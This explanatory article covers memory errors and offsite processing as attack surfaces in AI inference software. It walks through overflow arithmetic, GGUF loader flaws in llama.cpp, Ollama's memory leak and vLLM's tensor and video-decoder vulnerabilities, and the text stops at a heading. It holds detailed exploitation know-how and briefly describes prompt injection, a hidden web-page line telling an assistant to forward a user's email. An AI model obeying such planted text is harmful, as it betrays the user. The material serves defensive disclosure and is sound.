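# Buffer overflows and offsite processing as attack surfaces for AI systems

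## What are memory errors and offsite processing, and where do they touch an AI system?

A memory error is a programming fault that makes a program read or write memory it should not. Offsite processing means computing on data at a remote or third-party site that the data's owner does not control. Both are much older than today's AI, but they matter to it because a trained model cannot run by itself. The model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Ordinary software has to load the file, give the model a question and return the answer. Much of that software is written in C and C++, which leave the programmer to check memory access, and it often runs on another company's machines.

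An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can send input to a system or observe it. In an AI application, much of it lies outside the model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, examined three popular frameworks, the libraries that supply ready-made parts of neural networks. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code, while Caffe had some 127,000 but depended on 137 outside libraries. The researchers found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. Each CVE number publicly identifies one software flaw. All 15 flaws were in third-party packages, most of them for reading images. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the numbering scheme, drew on 39,080 CVE records for its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity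 from 0 to 10.

Newer evidence also points to ordinary software faults. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorted 295 GitHub security advisories for software that uses large language models (LLMs) and found 99 types of weakness, but no implementation fault unique to LLMs. The most common weakness was code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as if it were part of the program. It had 24 entries, more than any type of memory error.

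### One request, from the browser to the GPU and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a website and attaches a photograph, the browser encrypts both and sends them over the internet to the company behind the chatbot. That company may run its own model or rent one. Yucesoy and Li (2025), who work at the cloud firm Ubicloud, describe its rental service in *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)*. Ubicloud runs models such as Llama 4, whose weights Meta has released for download, and customers send their prompts to Ubicloud's web address. Each prompt then goes to one of several copies of vLLM, an open-source inference server, which is software that loads a model and answers requests.

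vLLM divides its work among several separate processes, typically six on a machine with four graphics processors (GPUs), according to its *Architecture Overview*. An API server receives the web request, splits the text into tokens (the word fragments a model works with), and replaces each token with a number. It also unpacks any image or sound. The request then goes to the engine core, which decides what runs when.

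The engine core processes several requests at once. In Yucesoy and Li's example, three requests of 3, 5 and 12 tokens arrive at a server that can handle 10 tokens per step. In the first step, the scheduler sends through both shorter requests in full and 2 tokens of the longest. In the next, it sends through 8 of the longest request's remaining 10 tokens, while the server generates one new token for each of the shorter requests. Requests from different users can therefore go through the GPU together in one tensor, a multi-dimensional array of numbers.

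One worker process per GPU holds the weights and runs the model through the framework PyTorch. PyTorch starts GPU kernels, small programs that run in many parallel threads on the GPU. The numbers pass through the model's layers in sequence; the model that Yucesoy and Li traced has 64. Each layer stores intermediate results in GPU memory so that the next token does not require the whole calculation again. These results are kept in a pool of fixed-size blocks that all current requests share. New tokens go back to the API server, which turns them into text and streams them to the browser.

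| Layer | Job | Usual language | Who may own the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Encrypts the question, shows the answer | C++ (browser), JavaScript (page) | The user or their employer |
| Network | Carries encrypted packets | Largely C | Telecom companies |
| Web server | Ends the encryption, picks a machine | C, C++ or Go | The chatbot company or a contractor |
| Input decoder | Makes tokens, unpacks images and sound | Python calling C, C++ or Rust | The model host |
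| Inference server | Queues and batches requests, manages GPU memory | Python with C++ and CUDA (vLLM); C and C++ (llama.cpp) | The model host |
| Framework | Carries out operations on tensors | Python on top of C++ and CUDA | The model host |
| GPU kernel | Does the arithmetic | Mostly CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++ | The model host, or a cloud company that rents it GPUs |

Python checks memory access, but a server written mostly in Python can still suffer overflows. *CWE-787*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of programming weaknesses, warns that they can occur where a safe language connects to native code. For example, Python hands the photograph's bytes to a decoding library, often one written in C, and whoever made the file chose every byte. A model file from a stranger can reach C or C++ code in much the same way.

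All these layers run on an operating system, whose core is also written in C on most servers. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) reports that memory-safety defects remain the largest class of serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Many flaws can survive even in heavily used code. In the same paper, a single run of an OpenAI model validated and patched 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let a local program gain extra privileges, at a cost of about $1,280 per flaw.

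### Four kinds of memory error

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data. C and C++ let a program read or write at an address it calculates, and neither language ensures that the address falls inside the right buffer.

A buffer overflow is a write past the end of a buffer, which replaces whatever data comes next. In the simplest example in MITRE's entry, a program stores a fourth number in an array with room for three.

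An out-of-bounds read also goes past the end of a buffer, but it only copies what it finds there, so the harm is disclosure rather than a change to memory. MITRE's *CWE-125* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that was made public in 2014. A sender could overstate the length of a message, and the server would reply with the message plus whatever lay after it in memory, possibly including private keys.

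A use-after-free error occurs when a program releases a piece of memory, keeps the old address, and later uses that address again. According to MITRE's *CWE-416*, the memory may by then belong to another part of the program, in which case a write damages valid data and a read may reveal it. On a server with many users, that data can come from another user's request.

An integer overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the space allotted to it. An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold values up to 4,294,967,295, and larger results wrap around, starting again from 0. MITRE's *CWE-190* gives an example from version 3.3 of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, which received a count of responses and multiplied it by 4 to find how many bytes to reserve. A count of 1,073,741,824 gives 4,294,967,296, which wraps around to 0. The program then reserved no space but still wrote the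 responses, causing a buffer overflow. Tensor software can make this mistake in many places because the size of a tensor is the product of its dimensions, and 65,536 rows of 65,536 entries also come to 4,294,967,296.

### Twelve bytes in an eight-byte buffer

A program might keep a small record for each user, with eight bytes for a name followed directly by a four-byte permission number. The program treats the user as ordinary if that number is zero and as an administrator otherwise. When it receives a name, it copies the whole name into the record without checking whether it fits in eight bytes.

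| Name received | Bytes 0–7 (name) | Bytes 8–11 (permission) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | empty | 0 |
| ANNA | ANNA | 0 |
| ALEXANDERSON | ALEXANDE | RSON, or 1,313,821,522 as a number |

The letters R, S, O and N have the character codes 82, 83, 79 and 78. Most processors read four bytes as one number with the lowest byte first, so the permission becomes 82 + 83 × 256 + 79 × 65,536 + 78 × 16,777,216, which is 1,313,821,522. Because that is not zero, Ms Alexanderson is now an administrator. This happened by accident, but an attacker would choose the last four bytes deliberately.

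The program doesn't crash in this case. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of the field by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, uses a very similar example and classes it as a data-only attack, in which the program keeps running its own instructions in a permitted order, but on false data. In an AI system, the neighbouring value might be part of a model's answer rather than a permission.

Now suppose the four bytes after the name hold an address, as they could on a 32-bit machine. Programs often store addresses, such as the return address the processor uses to find where to continue when a function finishes. The same twelve letters would send the processor to location 1,313,821,522. The program probably has no usable memory there, so the operating system would stop it, which on a server would cut off everyone with a request in progress. But an attacker who knows the program well could choose four bytes that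 form the address of useful instructions, and the processor would run those instead. Doing this over a network is a form of remote code execution, which means running instructions of the attacker's choice on someone else's machine. On an inference server, the attacker might then be able to read the weights and every user's prompts.

### How the basic protections interfere

Modern systems have several defenses against overflows. One is the stack canary, a random number that the compiler places between a function's local buffers and its return address. The program checks the number before the function returns. An overflow long enough to reach the return address overwrites the canary first, so the check fails. The twelve-letter name doesn't reach the canary, because the name's buffer and the permission number together take up exactly twelve bytes. A compiler can move separate variables out of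 an overflow's path, but C requires the fields of a single record to stay in order. Szekeres and colleagues point out that a canary also misses a write that goes directly to its target through a bad array index. Even when the check catches an overflow, the program usually shuts down, so the attacker still causes an outage.

Non-executable memory is a hardware setting that stops the processor from running instructions in areas meant for data. It defeats the oldest form of the attack, in which the overlong input contained the attacker's instructions. Attackers responded by redirecting the program to fragments of its existing code, chained together to do something new.

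To reuse fragments of a program's existing code, attackers need to know where those fragments are. Address randomisation (ASLR) makes this harder by placing program memory at unpredictable addresses. But an out-of-bounds read may reveal a single address, from which an attacker can often work out many others. Szekeres and colleagues listed six exploits of flaws from 2011 and 2012, in programs such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, that used such leaks to help get past both randomisation and non-executable memory. Crashes and leaks therefore deserve more attention than their modest effects suggest, because a leak can reveal the addresses an attacker needs to exploit a separate overflow.

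Those exploits are old, and defences have improved since. *SoK* concluded that attackers could defeat every protection then in use, but *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, from 2021, concludes that the same protections, together with newer checks on the order in which a program runs its instructions, can prevent most attacks that take over control. Neither paper gives much reason to think these protections stop attacks that alter data. In the toy overflow, the permission number sits eight bytes after the start of the name wherever randomisation puts the record, and the attack needs neither foreign code nor a return address. Checking whether the name is longer than eight bytes would do more against this attack than all three protections together.

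### When the computer belongs to someone else

Everything described so far could happen on a laptop with no network connection. Offsite processing creates a further problem, because remote software can expose the data to other people even when it works as its programmers intended.

Encryption solves only part of the problem. Encryption in transit protects the question on its way from the browser to the server that holds the key, and encryption in storage protects files on a disk, but ordinary computation needs readable numbers. For example, a language model uses a token's number early on to find a row in a table of learned values. Token 4,812 needs row 4,812, but an encrypted 4,812 is a different number that points to the wrong row or to none. The server therefore decrypts the data first, which leaves the tokens, intermediate results and answer readable in the memory of the processor and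 the GPU. Trusted execution environments are meant to protect data during computation by isolating it in hardware, even from the machine's operator. Special encryption schemes allow calculation on encrypted numbers, but they are much slower.

An attacker's opportunities depend on their position along the request's path. The provider is closest because its administrators control the machine. With enough access, they can inspect memory, record prompts or change answers before sending them. The provider counts as a potential adversary even if it is honest, because a dishonest employee or an intruder with an administrator's password could use the same access, and a court could order the provider to use it.

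The provider has its own suppliers, such as a cloud company that rents out the GPUs, a contractor that stores logs, and a firm that filters web traffic. Each supplier with access to the prompts is another place where they can leak. For example, a person using a chatbot built on Ubicloud's service deals with the chatbot company and may never have heard of Ubicloud, but the prompt passes through Ubicloud's servers in readable form.

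A fellow tenant, meaning another customer who shares the provider's hardware or service, is not allowed to read the machine's memory but can send it requests freely. The separation between tenants depends largely on the server software being correct. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) calls this separation a fundamental and often unstated assumption, and cites a bug in ChatGPT's serving system that caused a major leak between users in 2023. Sharing can also go wrong without malformed input. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) tested vLLM and a similar server, SGLang, with automatically varied sequences of overlapping requests and found 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers confirmed. Some let one request silently contaminate the output of another. Not all of these are memory errors in the strict sense, but a fellow tenant is the adversary who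 gains most from a memory error on a shared server, because it may expose data that the provider could already read.

The network observer has the least access. An internet provider, or whoever runs a café's wireless network, cannot read encrypted packets but can see their sizes and times. A reply that streams token by token produces a distinctive pattern in these. A side channel leaks information through timing, message size or physical effects rather than through the output itself.

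The same four parties matter to a company that puts its own model on rented GPUs. The company could lose the model's weights as well as the data.

### What separates these risks from prompt injection

Public discussion of AI security tends to focus on two other attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. For example, the attacker might hide a line in a web page telling an assistant to forward the user's email. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to produce a wrong output. In the best-known case, mentioned by the security company Sophos, researchers stuck small pieces of tape on stop signs and confused the kind of image-recognition model found in self-driving cars.

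Both attacks exploit what the model has learned, so they can succeed even when the software around it has no bugs. A memory error is a flaw in that software. If an image decoder has an overflow, a malformed photograph can crash the server before the model receives any input, regardless of what the photograph shows or how well the model behaves. The overflow has to be fixed in the decoder, for example by adding a missing length check, because retraining the model does not change that code. The same check would not stop the model from following an instruction in a well-formed sentence.

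Xiao and colleagues noted that an attacker who wants an image classifier to give the wrong label can either craft an adversarial example or use a memory error to overwrite the correct label after the model produces it. Someone who sees only the wrong label cannot tell which happened.

The attacks can also work in sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent, a model that can act through other software, if the agent has permission to write to a database. Permission to open files can make text dangerous in the same way. An attacker could use injected text to make an agent fetch an image from the attacker's website, and the image could then exploit a flaw in the image decoder.

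## How can loading a model file corrupt or leak memory?

A model file begins with a description of its contents. The loader, the part of an inference server that opens the file, uses that description to calculate how much memory to reserve, then copies the contents in. Whoever made the file chose the numbers used in that calculation. If the description is false or the loader miscalculates, the loader can read or write past the end of the reserved memory.

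The best-documented cases concern GGUF, a binary file format for model weights. It is used mainly by llama.cpp, an open-source C and C++ engine that people often use to run language models on their own machines. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) name llama.cpp as the engine behind Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects, so a mistake in its loader can affect many programs whose users are never told that they run llama.cpp.

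### What a GGUF file declares

The format's specification is *gguf.md* from ggml, the tensor library that llama.cpp is built on. A file begins with the four letters GGUF, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata entries come next and hold facts such as the model's name and architecture. A short description of each tensor follows, and the weights come last.

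| Declared in the file | Format | What a loader calculates from it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of metadata entries | 64-bit number | Count × size of one entry's record |
| Number of tensors | 64-bit number | Count × size of one tensor's record |
| Length of a piece of text | 64-bit number | Length, plus one byte to mark the end |
| Number of items in a list | 64-bit number | Count × bytes per item |
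| Dimensions of a tensor | Up to four 64-bit numbers | Their product × bytes per element |
| Type of a tensor's elements | 32-bit code | Bytes per element, from a table in the loader |
| Offset of a tensor | 64-bit number | Where that tensor's data begins |

Calculating how much memory a valid file needs is simple. A tensor with 4,096 rows of 4,096 elements has 16,777,216 elements, which take up 33,554,432 bytes at 2 bytes each. llama.cpp's loader rounds each tensor's size up to a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the file sets a different alignment, and adds up the sizes. It can then reserve one large block of memory and find each tensor inside it by its offset.

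The specification sets some limits, such as 64 bytes for a tensor's name and, currently, four dimensions for a tensor. But most counts and lengths are 64-bit numbers, to leave room for larger models, and these can go up to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Storing that number takes only eight bytes, so a tiny file can declare an enormous tensor.

### How a large count becomes a small buffer

A model loader can make the same mistake as OpenSSH in the earlier example. Suppose it calculates with 32-bit numbers and needs an 8-byte record for every item, and a file declares 536,870,913 items:

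536,870,913 × 8 = 4,294,967,304 = 4,294,967,296 + 8

The full product, 4,294,967,304, doesn't fit in 32 bits, so it wraps round to 8. The loader therefore reserves only 8 bytes, but its loop uses the original count and is set to run 536,870,913 times. The first record fills the buffer, and the second overwrites whatever comes after it in memory.

The loader has to check the count before multiplying, because a product of 8 bytes looks like an ordinary memory request. Division avoids producing a number that is too large, so the loader can divide the 32-bit maximum of 4,294,967,295 by 8, round down to 536,870,911, and reject any count above that. Using 64-bit arithmetic raises the limit but doesn't remove the problem, since GGUF's counts are also 64-bit and multiplying them can still exceed it.

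These buffers are usually on the heap, the area of memory where a program reserves blocks while it runs. The block next to a buffer might contain part of another tensor, a user's prompt, or an address that the program will use later.

### Two years of overflows in llama.cpp

The first set of findings came from the data company Databricks in January 2024. In *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Archibald described six flaws in the GGUF loader and found that it did almost no bounds checking on the file. Four of the flaws followed the pattern above. The loader multiplied a count from the file by the size of a record, reserved only enough memory for the wrapped result, and then copied in the full count of records. In the fifth, the loader added one byte to the declared length of a text, which wrapped to zero if the length was already the largest possible value. In the sixth, the loader used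 the type code to look up a size in a table without checking that the table had an entry for that code.

The developers merged fixes six days after Archibald first contacted them. Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, covered the same text-reading function in a separate report, *llama.cpp GGUF library gguf_fread_str heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), and rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

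A related mistake appeared in June 2025, in the code that loads a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, llama.cpp converted a very large token length to a signed 32-bit number before comparing it with the space available. A signed number uses half of its range for negative values, so a length of 3,000,000,000 becomes −1,294,967,296. A negative length is smaller than any buffer size, so the check passed, and the copy then used the original length.

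CVE-2025-53630 followed in July, with an overflow in the sum of the tensor sizes. Each size could fit in 64 bits while the total did not, so the total wrapped and the loader reserved too small a block. The loader calculated each tensor's position by adding its declared offset to the start of the block, which placed some tensors outside it. Any later use of those tensors touched memory that belonged to something else. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* (2025) lists out-of-bounds reads and writes as possible results.

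The repair protected that sum but not the next calculation. A loader needs memory for both the tensors' data and its own records about them, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-27940 llama.cpp* (2026) places the new flaw in the calculation of this total, called mem_size. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 4,294,967,200 bytes of data would pass a check on the data alone, but adding 200 bytes of records would wrap the total round to 104. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), published in March, states that the earlier fix "overlooked some areas" and that the loader would write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the buffer. Build 8146 of llama.cpp fixed the flaw.

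CVE-2026-33298 became public less than two weeks later, although the developers had already fixed it in an earlier build, 7824. The bug was in ggml_nbytes, a function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. GCVE's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor* (2026) reports that the function could return 4 MB for a tensor that would need exabytes (one exabyte is a million million megabytes). The project's own advisory, llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), explains that the loader checked whether the number of elements would fit in 64 bits, but not whether the number of bytes would. At 4 bytes per element, the byte count can overflow even when the element count does not.

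CVE-2025-53630 and CVE-2026-33298 are similar flaws, but the first has a severity score of 8.9 and the second 7.8. The ratings use different versions of CVSS and different assumptions about how the file arrives. The first is for an attack over a network that requires no action by the victim, while the second is for an attack that requires someone to open the file on their own machine. Either rating can be right, depending on whether the program automatically accepts models from strangers.

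### Why the same kind of error returned

To calculate how much memory a model needs, a loader multiplies each tensor's dimensions, converts elements to bytes, rounds up, adds the tensors together and then adds space for its own records. Any of these steps can overflow, and a check at one step gives little assurance that the next is safe. CVE-2026-27940 is the clearest example, because the developers had examined the same function eight months earlier and protected one sum in it but not the other.

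C and C++ make such omissions hard to see because when an unsigned calculation wraps, the program continues with the smaller number and gives no error or warning. Genuine models never come near the limits, so the loader can open thousands of them correctly and pass every ordinary test. The fault appears only with a deliberately malformed file or a test written to expose it.

The two fixes have similar titles, which suggests how little the problem changed. llama.cpp answered the 2024 reports with *gguf : add input validation, prevent integer overflows*, and two years later build 8146 included *ggml/gguf : prevent integer overflows*. The later change was broader than a one-line repair. The release notes list overflow checks in several functions, a new test for the mem_size calculation, and a comparison of declared list lengths with the file size. That comparison is especially useful because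 it doesn't depend on getting every multiplication right. A 1,000-byte file cannot contain a million items, and a count small enough to pass the check will normally be far too small to cause an overflow.

Even so, the error remained in the code llama.cpp uses to reload the intermediate results of a conversation from a saved file. Averlon's *CVE-2026-43629* reports that, from build 4882 to build 9058, the loader multiplied a count from the saved file without checking for overflow. An attacker would need permission to write to the folder with the saved files, so the flaw is harder to reach than one in a downloaded model. But build 9058 came well after build 8146, so new overflow checks in the GGUF code had not led anyone to fix the same multiplication in a different file reader.

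That flaw was one of ten that Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, published in August 2026. GGUF metadata was one of three parts of llama.cpp they had chosen to review closely. Five of the ten flaws were still unpatched when they checked on June 1, and they released their own patches for those five. They had been unable to complete the disclosure process with the project's maintainers. Staffing may be part of the reason. According to llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, the maintainers are volunteers who work "on a reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

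The sequence of published flaws is evidence that fixing one reported calculation at a time leaves other faulty ones in place. The number of flaws is weaker evidence that the code is getting worse, because a popular program attracts more researchers, and they tend to look near the last bug.

### Reading too far: Bleeding Llama

A model file can also cause harm when the loader's arithmetic is correct. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes such a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, in versions of Ollama before 0.17.1. Ollama is an open-source program for downloading and running models, often as a server for several people.

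Ollama lets a user upload a GGUF file and turn it into a new model. During this process, Ollama can convert the weights to another number format, usually a less precise one that takes up less memory. It calculates how many elements to convert by multiplying each tensor's declared dimensions, then reads that many from memory. The vulnerable versions never checked whether the file contained enough data for that many elements.

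Take a file that declares a tensor of 1,024 × 1,024 elements at 2 bytes each but supplies only 1 KB of data:

| | Elements | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 (2 MB) |
| Supplied | 512 | 1,024 (1 KB) |
| Read from beyond the data | 1,048,064 | 2,096,128 |

The size calculation correctly gives two megabytes for those dimensions, without integer overflow. That is modest for a tensor, so neither checked multiplication nor a generous upper limit would detect the problem. The converter processes the 512 real elements, then continues through the heap, treating whatever it finds as weights. About 99.95% of its output comes from memory unrelated to the file.

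Other people's requests pass through the same memory. In Cyera's demonstration, three users were chatting with a Llama 3.1 model on a test server. The researchers recovered users' prompts and system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. They also recovered environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and access keys for other services. If engineers had connected a coding assistant to the server, the contents of their files could be in memory too. Ollama saved the converted data as part of the new model, and an attacker could collect it using Ollama's normal function for publishing models. The server did not require a password at any point.

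Most of Ollama is written in Go, which normally prevents this by storing a length along with each stretch of data and stopping the program if it tries to read beyond that length. But Go also has a package called unsafe, which lets programmers work with bare memory addresses, for example to pass data quickly to a C library. Code that uses it has to do its own checking. Cyera found that Ollama used unsafe in only one place, and the flaw was there. That code passed the conversion routine an address and a number of elements, but the routine had no independent record of where the real data ended.

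According to Cyera, the corrected version checks the number of elements against the actual size of the buffer before any conversion starts. In the example, it would reject the file because 1,048,576 elements need 2 MB and the buffer holds only 1 KB.

Sources disagree about who was exposed. Cyera scores the flaw 9.1, counts about 300,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet, and says Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. In GitHub's advisory, reproduced in Renovate's *fix(deps): update module github.com/ollama/ollama to v0.17.1 [security]* (2026), the score is 8.8 and the default is 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. Many operators use a documented setting to open the server to other machines, according to the advisory. GitHub is more likely to be right about the default, since The Hacker News also gives 127.0.0.1 for Ollama's Windows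 app. The risk to someone running Ollama on a laptop with its default settings was therefore much smaller than Cyera's description suggests. That doesn't apply to a shared company server, which has to accept connections from other machines.

### Nine weeks between the fix and the warning

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on February 2, 2026. Ollama acknowledged it on February 25, showed the researchers a proposed fix and asked them to apply for a CVE number themselves. The next day Cyera warned that users wouldn't know to update quickly unless the fix was labeled as a security fix. The release notes for version 0.17.1 list six changes, including support for more models and better memory use, but no security fix.

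Cyera asked MITRE for a CVE number on March 2 and still had none on April 26. It then asked Echo, another organisation that can assign them, which assigned one in two days. The CVE record appeared on May 1, 65 days after Ollama shared its fix.

During those weeks, an administrator who read the release notes had no particular reason to install the update, but an attacker could compare the old and new public source code and notice the added check. Many automatic tools couldn't flag the update as a security fix, because they depend on published advisories. On May 8, Renovate, a program that proposes updates to a project's libraries, offered the new version as a security update to one project that was still using Ollama 0.3.6.

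Cyera was probably not the only one to find the flaw. *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes an almost identical error under a different number, CVE-2026-5757. Here too, Ollama used an element count from the file without checking it against the data, and the unsafe package let the program read beyond the buffer. Jeremy Brown found this error with the help of AI. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified Ollama on February 9, a week after Cyera did, but got no answer. On April 22 it announced that no patch was available.

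The descriptions suggest that the two reports concern the same fault. If they do, that announcement was about two months out of date when it appeared. The match is an inference, because CERT/CC's note doesn't mention version 0.17.1. Either way, two parties had reported nearly the same weakness within a week of each other, so it is risky to assume that no attacker had noticed it.

### Pickle files and data-only formats

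GGUF is safer in one important respect than PyTorch's traditional .pt and .pth files, which many researchers have used to share models. Those files rely on pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one of those instructions can call a function named in the file. This is useful for restoring complicated objects, but the function could also delete files or start another program.

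Opening a pickle file from a stranger can give the stranger control of the computer, even if Python, PyTorch and the operating system have no bugs. A length check would not prevent this, because the loader is working as the format's designers intended. PyTorch can restrict which functions a file may call, and newer versions do so by default, but then it no longer accepts everything that pickle allows.

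Data-only formats, such as GGUF and safetensors (from the AI company Hugging Face), have no instruction for calling a function. Both hold tensors and a description of their types, shapes and positions. A correct loader can only read such a file as data or reject it, which removes the simplest way to hide malicious code in a model.

This benefit depends on the loader being correct. The CVE-2026-27940 overflow let an attacker use a file containing no instructions to overwrite a program's memory with chosen bytes, and an attacker who can do that may be able to run code. This is harder than using a pickle file, which only requires the victim to open it. The attacker needs a flaw in the particular version of the loader and usually has to get past protections such as address randomisation. A loader flaw can also be fixed without changing the format, so legitimate GGUF files still work after the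 update. A leak like Bleeding Llama doesn't require the attacker to run any code.

Users can't tell whether a model file is safe to open from its format alone. llama.cpp reads weights from a data-only format, but under its security policy, users should still run models from unknown sources only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine.

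## How can a request corrupt the memory of a running AI server?

An operator can keep out malicious model files by loading models only from trusted sources. Requests are harder to control because many servers are meant to answer strangers. A request can contain text, settings, images, video or tensors. The server runs all of these through parsers, the code that turns incoming bytes into data the program can use. Servers also parse the model's output, for example to extract a command for another program, so operators should treat that output as untrusted too.

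A single number in a request can corrupt a server's memory. llama.cpp's server lets a client set how many old tokens to discard when a conversation fills the available space. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026), the server took this number from the request without checking whether it was negative. A negative number could make the server write outside a buffer once the space was full.

The missing check is harder to spot in the next cases because the faulty code relied on something outside itself: a library's default setting, a video decoder, another part of the same program, or a machine on the same private network.

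### Tensors sent as input

vLLM can accept prompt embeddings instead of text. These are tensors containing the learned values that the server would otherwise look up for each token, and an application might send them if it has already done that step itself. With this option on, a client can pass a tensor, along with a description of its shape and contents, to PyTorch's C++ code.

Tensors that are mostly zeros are often sent in sparse form, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. To turn a sparse tensor into an ordinary one, PyTorch reserves a buffer with room for every element and writes each listed value at its position. A tensor with 4 rows of 4 elements takes up 64 bytes at 4 bytes per element. Its rows are numbered 0 to 3, so row 9 doesn't exist. If the sparse tensor lists a value for the first element of row 9 and nothing checks the row number, PyTorch calculates that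 the row starts at element 36, or byte 144, and writes the value 80 bytes past the end of the buffer.

An attacker can do more with this than with the overlong name in the earlier example, which had to overwrite everything between the buffer and its target. Here the attacker chooses both the value and where to write it, without changing the memory in between.

PyTorch has a check that rejects such positions, but it was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* attributes this to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0. A later vLLM advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), says the check has been off by default since about version 2.0, for performance reasons. The two dates may refer to different parts of PyTorch. vLLM treated tensors loaded by PyTorch as valid, but PyTorch ran the check only if the calling program turned it on. PyTorch's documentation page *check_sparse_tensor_invariants* still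 lists the check as off by default.

The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. A malformed tensor could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists the attack as requiring only low privileges, such as those of an ordinary customer's account.

vLLM needed several attempts to close the gap. Version 0.11.1 only switched prompt embeddings off by default, so any operator who switched them on again still had the flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), the missing check remained a problem until version 0.13.0.

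NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) describes a weakness later found in the check itself. PyTorch's check has one switch for the whole process. vLLM saved the switch's current setting, turned it on, loaded the tensor and restored the old setting. If two tensors load at the same time, the first can finish and turn the switch back off while the second is still loading, and the second then goes through unchecked. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which operation finishes first. Version 0.26.0 fixed it in August 2026, nearly nine months after the original advisory. PyTorch also lets a program request the check for an individual tensor, which avoids the shared switch.

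A sparse tensor can take up too much memory even if all its positions are valid, because its shape is set separately from the values it lists. One with 300,000 rows of 300,000 elements needs 360 billion bytes when converted to ordinary form, however few values it lists. According to vLLM's documentation, a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gigabytes this way. vLLM now calculates the full size before converting the tensor and by default rejects anything over 2 GiB (about 2.1 billion bytes).

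vLLM similarly limits the memory that decoded audio may take up, because a false sample rate can get around its earlier limit on the length of recordings. A program calculates the length by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate, which it reads from the file. A billion samples at 16,000 per second last more than 17 hours, but if the file gives the rate as a billion per second, they appear to last one second.

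### A leaked address and a video decoder

CVE-2026-22778, which vLLM's developers published in February 2026, combined two flaws. In the first, when a client sent an invalid image that the Python imaging library PIL could not identify, vLLM returned PIL's whole error message to the client. That message included the heap address of an object in the server's memory.

Error messages like this help programmers find faults, but a leaked address weakens address randomisation. NVD gives the advisory's estimate that the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. Four billion is roughly 2³², the number of possibilities when 32 binary digits of an address are unknown, and 8 is 2³, so the message revealed about 29 of the 32 digits. At one guess per minute, trying every possibility would take more than 8,000 years without the leak and eight minutes with it.

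The second flaw was in the video decoder. vLLM used the library OpenCV to decode video, and OpenCV came with its own copy of FFmpeg, a widely used set of media decoders written mostly in C. FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also be used for video frames, stores brightness and colour in separate buffers. The colour buffers are often smaller, because people notice less detail in colour. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the file can specify which data belongs to which channel, and that the decoder followed those instructions without checking that the data would fit in the buffer.

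A frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels commonly has 2,073,600 bytes of brightness data, while each colour channel has half as many rows and columns and needs only 518,400 bytes. If the decoder writes the brightness data into a colour buffer, it overwrites 1,555,200 bytes of neighbouring memory. Both sizes are correct, so this overflow doesn't come from faulty multiplication, as the ones in GGUF loaders do. The decoder could have prevented it by comparing the size of the data with the size of the buffer before writing.

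Together, the flaws could give an attacker control of the server. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, the attacker only had to send a link to a video, because vLLM would fetch and decode the video itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that a default vLLM installation requires no login. Servers with an access key were also exposed, because one route processed the input before checking the key. The severity score was 9.8.

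The full attack worked only on servers running a model that accepts video. A company using vLLM for a text-only chatbot was not exposed to it, but a scanner that checks only version numbers would flag both kinds of server.

vLLM 0.14.1 removed addresses from the error messages and moved to a corrected version of OpenCV. The decoder flaw already had its own number by then. Google published MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), the official record of the FFmpeg overflow, on September 9, 2025, almost five months before the vLLM advisory. An administrator who updated FFmpeg on the server during that time would not have changed the copy inside OpenCV.

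Companies that get vLLM as part of a larger product may wait even longer. NVD's change history shows that Red Hat added version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server to the list of affected products on June 29, 2026, along with references to three security advisories.

### A model unloaded too early

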